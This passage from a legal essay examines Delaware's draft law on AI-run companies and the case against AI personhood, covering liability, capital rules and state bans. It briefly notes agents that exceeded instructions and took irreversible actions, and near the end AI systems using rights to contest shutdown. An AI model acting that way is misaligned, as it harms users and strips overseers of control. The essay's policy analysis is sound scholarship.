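The agent speaks for an AIC in business, but under section 81-702 "only the member" may start a lawsuit in its name. An agent could prepare a claim, but the member would have to decide to bring it. This gives the agent less power than the scheme's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz expects agents to file lawsuits as well as defend them.

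The restriction is useful because an agent that could sue without permission might file thousands of weak claims at almost no cost. It does not cover defending a case, which the agent could presumably do through a lawyer. The registered agent must also send the legal papers to the member representative, so a human should at least know about the case.

### Loyalty to a company that the member can dissolve

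Section 81-405 requires the member to treat the AIC with loyalty and care. A shebait owes an idol similar duties, but cannot end the idol's existence and keep its land. The member can dissolve the AIC at any time and take whatever remains after paying its debts. The member can also take profits while the company is running, and can rewrite the company's statement of purpose. Retraining the agent doesn't require the member to change the company's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent's design and training stays accurate.

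Because of these rights, the duty of loyalty matters little while the AIC can pay its debts. The company has no welfare of its own, and if the member takes its money, the only owner who loses is the member. Delaware judges have generally let directors run a solvent company with a single owner for that owner's benefit. The duty matters when the company might fail, because every dollar the member takes then leaves less to repay creditors.

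Suppose an AIC has $900,000 in cash, no debts and a minimum capital of $500,000. Its agent has found a fault in its software that would cost $300,000 to repair. The member can take almost $400,000 as profit and leave the fault unrepaired. The agent may also decide on payments to the member, but this is no safeguard, since the member can train the agent to favour such payments. A customer later harmed by the fault may well think the member was disloyal to the company.

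The customer could not sue on that ground, because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. The member would have to sue itself.

| | Sue the member for disloyalty to the AIC | Make the member add capital | Ask a court to dissolve the AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No | No | No |
| Creditor | No | Yes | Yes, for cause |
| Attorney General or Secretary of State | No | No | Yes, for cause |
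| Later member, after a sale | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

A court can also appoint a receiver to wind up an AIC. The draft lets a company bring lawsuits while it is winding up, so a receiver might be able to sue a disloyal member, but the words "only the member" suggest that the receiver could not.

In *Bishwanath*, the Supreme Court of India let a worshipper sue on an idol's behalf because managers rarely admit their own defaults. Members of AICs will be no more willing to admit theirs. Creditors have one advantage over worshippers, which is that they can demand more capital without proving misconduct. That remedy fails when the member has no money, and a claim for disloyalty might then be the only way to reach property the member had transferred to someone else. Letting creditors and receivers bring such claims when an AIC cannot pay its debts would largely solve this problem.

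### When no member remains

An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. An individual stops being a member on death or when a court appoints a guardian for them, and an organisation stops being one when it dissolves or goes bankrupt. After dissolving, the AIC exists only to collect what it is owed, pay its debts and hand over the remainder. An idol, by contrast, keeps its land when the office of shebait is vacant, and a court can appoint somebody to manage it.

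The difference makes sense because worshippers expect an endowment to outlast every manager, whereas nobody needs a particular AIC to last for centuries. Leibo and colleagues worry about an agent that trades for years without an owner, and dissolution means that an AIC could not lawfully do so. But dissolution would also end a healthy business whose member went bankrupt for unrelated reasons, even if a buyer was ready to take over. Giving a court a short period to approve a new member would avoid this.

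A company's software can keep running after the company is dissolved. Applicants must swear that they can shut the AI agent down, but a bankrupt member may have no staff left to do it. The last member's legal representative "may" wind up the AIC but is not obliged to. A court can appoint a receiver, who would need the passwords. The draft would be safer if it required each member to deposit them with the registered agent.

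After a dissolved AIC publishes a notice, most people with claims it did not know about have three years to sue. But participants must keep their records for only two years after leaving the trial, so a customer who discovers a loss late and sues in the third year could find that the AIC has lawfully deleted the agent's log.

### Many small companies with one owner

Claudio Zucca, who works at the European Investment Bank, treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners would still take enough care. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore divide a business among many of them, each with little capital, which makes a capital requirement for each entity ineffective.

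If the Secretary of State set the minimum in proportion to a company's size, an owner could form one AIC with $5 million or ten with $500,000 each. If one agent caused a $3 million loss, the single large company would pay in full. One of the ten small companies would pay the victim only $500,000, and the other nine would keep their combined $4.5 million. A flat minimum would make splitting more expensive, but it would be too low for a large business.

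The duty to add capital would defeat this plan if one solvent member owned all ten AICs, since it would have to top up whichever one failed. An owner would avoid that by forming ten LLCs and making each the member of one AIC, much as shipping groups put each ship in its own company. Each product needs a separate application, and during the trial the committee could refuse applications that used this structure. The draft does not limit how many AICs a single owner may control, which would matter more if Delaware later let anyone form them. Zucca proposes adding together the liabilities of all entities under common control. In Delaware, control would have to be traced through the members to their owners.

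His second point concerns entities that run on the same AI model. If a defect in the model made each of the ten agents cause a $3 million loss, the victims would be owed $30 million and the companies would have $5 million between them. Merging the companies would not help, because the total would still be $5 million. The developer is best able to prevent such a defect, but Zucca finds that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm.

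Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors, except that the victims never agreed to take the risk and cannot charge for it. Rules on such sales require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk. He calculates that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model could not pay, which is $25 million in this example. If nobody could observe how carefully the developer had worked, it would have to bear the full $30 million.

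Higher capital requirements might not solve this. Insurance regulators often require enough capital for a 99.5% chance of survival, which doesn't cover disasters rarer than about one in 200. A company gains little by preventing a disaster that would exhaust its capital, and a defect shared by many agents could cause such a disaster. Zucca would make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold their own capital.

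The Delaware draft has no special rule for developers. A victim could sue a developer under ordinary law, but would have to prove that the model was defective, not just badly used. An AIC does not have to carry insurance either, although it may buy cover for itself and its member. Insurers would have to design new policies for a company with no human directors. *Brave New World*, a post on the directors' and officers' insurance blog The D&O Diary, calls the AIC arguably an entirely new challenge for the industry. If insurers charged more for agents that shared a widely used model, owners would have a reason to vary the models they use.

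## The case for keeping duties with humans and denying AI personhood

Delaware's draft law would require a human or organisation to be responsible for every company that an AI agent runs. Opponents of AI personhood argue that such a requirement makes personhood unnecessary, because if someone is always responsible for an AI system, a court can hold them liable.

### Suing the company behind the software

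After its chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible, as *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

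On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California did not need to sue the software to bring this case.

AI systems can also make contracts without being persons. The law professor Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that American statutes already recognise contracts that software makes for its users. If the software makes a mistake, the law treats the software as an extension of the user.

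Several people may be responsible for the same AI system, and Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, accepts that the law has not yet settled when the programmer, the company or the user is liable. A victim may therefore face three defendants who blame one another. A statute that named one of them as the liable party would help the victim, but adding the AI system as a fourth defendant would not help much.

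### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a "specific legal status for robots" in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that had to make good any damage they caused. The Parliament also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots as options, and none of these requires a robot to be a person.

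In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personality. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and was wrong to assume that victims would be unable to prove who was liable. They also rejected comparisons with existing legal persons, writing that a robot, unlike a company, has no humans who represent and direct it, and that a trust would still ultimately need a human trustee.

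The letter's point about trusts is an objection only to giving robots personhood without human representatives. Indian law has always required a human to act for an idol, and a legislature could require the same for a robot. The letter is more convincing on liability, because a robot with a human trustee would still need money to pay its victims.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. The European Union instead revised its rules on defective products in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the revised rules require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied them.

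### Personhood as a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main legal objection in 2017. They feared that people would hide behind electronic persons to escape liability, and that nobody could hold the electronic persons themselves to account. Chesterman applies the objection to self-driving cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing.

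The shield could also make accidents more likely. Suppose a developer can spend $200,000 on tests that cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 1%. The value of the tests to the developer is

**Fall in the chance of an accident × the loss the developer would bear**

If the developer is liable for the whole loss, the tests save it $400,000 on average, so they are worth buying. If the AI system is the only defendant and the developer has given it $1 million, the tests save the developer $40,000, and it has no financial reason to run them. The developer would have to give the system more than $5 million before the tests saved more than they cost.

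A legislature could require a fund of that size, but Kalantry doubts that anyone could set the right amount, because nobody knows how much harm AI systems might do. Some scholars would let victims sue a developer that had used the AI system to commit fraud. Kalantry answers that American judges seldom "pierce the veil" of a company in this way.

These are good reasons to distrust a small fund, but limited liability shields the developer, not naming the AI system as a defendant. American creditors can sue a ship and its owner in the same case, and a statute could let victims sue an AI system and its developer together. Bryson and her co-authors' objection is decisive only against proposals that would release the developer from liability.

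AI personhood could also give companies new rights to invoke. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) say the closest comparison is with corporate rights, which they think have strengthened the owners of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

Some AI companies already claim constitutional protection for what their chatbots write. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a free-speech right under the First Amendment to receive the chatbot's words, and that the law on defective products did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument. If the chatbot had been a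 legal person, the company could also have argued that the chatbot had its own right to speak.

### Registration without personhood

Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He does not think corporate personhood supports AI personhood, because a company is made up of humans, while an AI system is merely something humans have made. He would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside to cover possible harm. In fields such as trading and logistics, AI systems might have a limited "agency status" that lets them act for humans but never in their own name.

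He sums up his advice as "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". He uses "guardianship" to mean that AI systems remain property, with their makers responsible for harm and their users for misuse. Makers and users are then more like a dog's owner than a shebait, who must act for the idol's benefit.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes how such responsibility might work. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry would link every AI agent to an identified legal person. That person would write the agent's mandate in ordinary language and code. Before each important act, a separate program would check the mandate and normally allow the act, block it or refer it to a human. If an agent could spend up to $10,000 on stock, for example, an $8,000 order would go through and a $12,000 order would wait for approval. The program would keep a record, and the responsible person could revoke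 the agent's authority.

The design addresses a weakness in the comparison between AI agents and children. A parent can supervise a child because both act at human speed, but nobody can watch an agent that takes thousands of steps a minute, so the responsible person has to make most decisions in advance.

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the architecture has limits. A badly written mandate could do more harm than none, a human might approve requests without reading them, and determined operators could stay outside the system. The architecture's designers are comparing agents with and without these controls in computer simulations but have not published the results. They also leave personhood open, since the architecture could attach duties directly to an AI agent if the law ever recognised one as a person.

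The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, are more firmly opposed. Their paper, *The Rights Monster* (2026), calls for human control over AI systems, compulsory registration and decisions that people can read in court. They want a "natural person", meaning a living human, in control, whereas the architecture would accept a company. Their rule would prevent an owner from putting only a company with no assets in charge. But a living human may have no money either, so the rule would still need compulsory insurance.

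Hoel and Aguirre mainly fear that a few rights would lead to many more. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) begins with AI-run companies like those in the Delaware draft. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI system that ran a company could use them all. Unlike a company, it could also argue for its own rights, and people would readily think of it as human. If AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters.

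The voting example is weak, because companies have gained many other rights without getting the vote in American elections. Political spending is a more realistic danger. The US Supreme Court held in 2010 that companies have a constitutional right to spend independently on elections, so Delaware might not be able to deny that right only to AI-run companies. An owner could replace an agent that misused the right, but only after noticing the misuse.

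Legal experience with idols is mixed evidence that granting limited personhood leads to broader rights. In the Sabarimala case, lawyers argued that a deity's ownership of a temple gave it constitutional rights, but Justice Chandrachud rejected the argument. Judges may find it harder to refuse an AI that can argue for itself.

### American laws against AI personhood

Four states have banned AI personhood.

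| State | Year of enactment | What the law covers besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
| Utah | 2024 | Land, atmospheric gases, weather, plants, animals and inanimate objects |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine |

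The early laws denying AI personhood were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Idaho's governor signed the first in March 2022, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022), eight months before ChatGPT's release. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), none of the things listed "shall be granted personhood", but companies and other entities that the state already recognised keep their status.

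Tennessee's law is the first of the four to deal only with technology. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which included attempts to run chatbots for public office and a company's appointment of a robot as chief executive. The bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy, and became law in April.

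Kalantry studied the reasons legislators in Idaho and Utah gave for denying AI personhood. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho bill, said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." Kalantry concludes that legislators in both states equate legal persons with genetic humans, which cannot explain why they also accept companies as legal persons. She agrees that AI systems should not be legal persons, but because they have no interests of their own and because personhood would leave the people they harm worse off.

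Alexander and Caviola (2026) report that since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI personhood. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further than the four laws by declaring that AI systems are not sentient. Under these bills, an AI system could not marry, own property, hold corporate office or be held responsible for harm.

In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, proposed a law that would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The liability provision matters more because defendants already try to blame AI systems, while no American court treats those systems as persons.

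Kalantry explains that defendants in California cannot avoid a civil claim by arguing that the AI system acted autonomously. This rule doesn't mention personhood, and it addresses blame-shifting more directly than a ban on personhood, although defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### Whether a ban would block a lawsuit like a ship's

A ship can be a defendant without having any rights of its own. Idaho's ban on AI personhood appears among the state's rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit, so it might seem to prevent an AI agent from being sued in the same way. The ban also covers inanimate objects, which, read literally, include ships and idols. But creditors could still have a ship arrested in Idaho, because federal courts hear such cases under federal law.

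State courts also hear cases against things, such as forfeiture cases against cars and cash. Idaho's statute forbids personhood but doesn't forbid seizure, so the legislature could probably still let victims sue an AI agent's software and bank account.

The bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would create more difficulty because under them an AI system could not bear responsibility for harm. They would rule out a personification theory, in which the AI itself is liable, but probably not a procedural one, in which the owner is the real defendant. Missouri could therefore pass its bill and still let creditors seize an AI agent's assets, much as it once let them sue a steamboat by name.

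An agent with no known owner would be harder to deal with, since under these bills it could not legally own the money in its account. Heirs, the state or a former customer might claim the money ahead of the victims. A deposit held for victims by a public registrar would avoid this problem.

The four existing laws do not clearly prevent an AI system from running a company because, as Alexander and Caviola point out, they do not address whether something that is not a person can do so. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons without legislation, and a later legislature could still reverse them.

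### Missing owners and harm that nobody could foresee

The usual reply to the case against AI personhood is that some owners cannot be found. Under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, nobody could register an ownerless agent, and an agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired. Registered businesses would then refuse to deal with it. This would limit further harm but would not compensate anyone the agent had already injured.

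Even when the owner is known, a victim may be unable to prove fault. Alexander and Caviola imagine a case in which an advanced agent commits a crime on its own initiative and no human or company was clearly negligent. Like Salib and Goldstein, they think legal status might help by giving the agent something to lose.

*Law at the Speed of AI* answers that negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Companies have already reported that agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A business whose agent deletes a customer's files can therefore hardly call the loss unforeseeable. The answer is less convincing if an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

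Legislators could cover that case with strict liability, which makes someone pay even if they were not at fault. Alexander and Caviola accept that this may be enough for today's language models. Strict liability can be harsh on a careful business, but the business, like the owners of the steamship China, profits from the activity and can insure against the liability. If insurers will not cover an agent at any reasonable price, that may be a good reason not to use it.

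It also matters which human has to pay. A hospital employee who had to approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each, and so would have little control over the decisions they signed. An article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) compares Spain and France and argues that a human's formal presence is not enough for liability based on fault. A court should ask whether the person could actually control the process and whether they did.

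A rule that only required a human signature could create the same problem as electronic personhood, because a hospital could still shift the blame to someone with few assets, in this case an employee. Keeping duties with humans works only if the duties fall on those who choose the system, set the workload and can afford to pay.

### Consciousness and the off-switch

Alexander and Caviola also object that bans are premature, because scientists disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient", but a law cannot make this true.

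The objection is strong against the bills that declare AI systems non-sentient, but much weaker against the Idaho and Tennessee laws, which do not mention consciousness. Idaho could ban cruelty to AI systems, as in Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act, and still deny them personhood.

Alexander and Caviola worry that laws denying AI personhood will be hard to repeal. They may be right, but it would probably be harder to take rights away from AI systems that had already used those rights to gain money and influence. Evidence that AI systems can suffer would be the strongest reason to grant them rights quickly, since any delay would harm them.

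Hoel and Aguirre try to avoid this risk. They argue that human-like personhood requires a unified, lasting consciousness that can feel pleasure and pain, and that current AI systems are unlikely to have one. They recommend building "qualiaphobic" systems, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If this worked, denying personhood to such a system would wrong nobody. But developers would need to know which designs cannot be conscious, and scientists do not agree on that.

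Some opponents of AI rights, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, fear that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even if an AI system had a right to continue to exist. The authorities could suspend the system and store its weights and current state so that they could restart it later, but permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

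Courts can allow a ship to be seized before holding a hearing, so giving AI systems rights might not delay an initial shutdown. But those rights could make it harder to keep a dangerous system switched off. A developer can currently do so without asking a court. Unlike an arrested ship, an AI system with rights could instruct lawyers to contest its shutdown.
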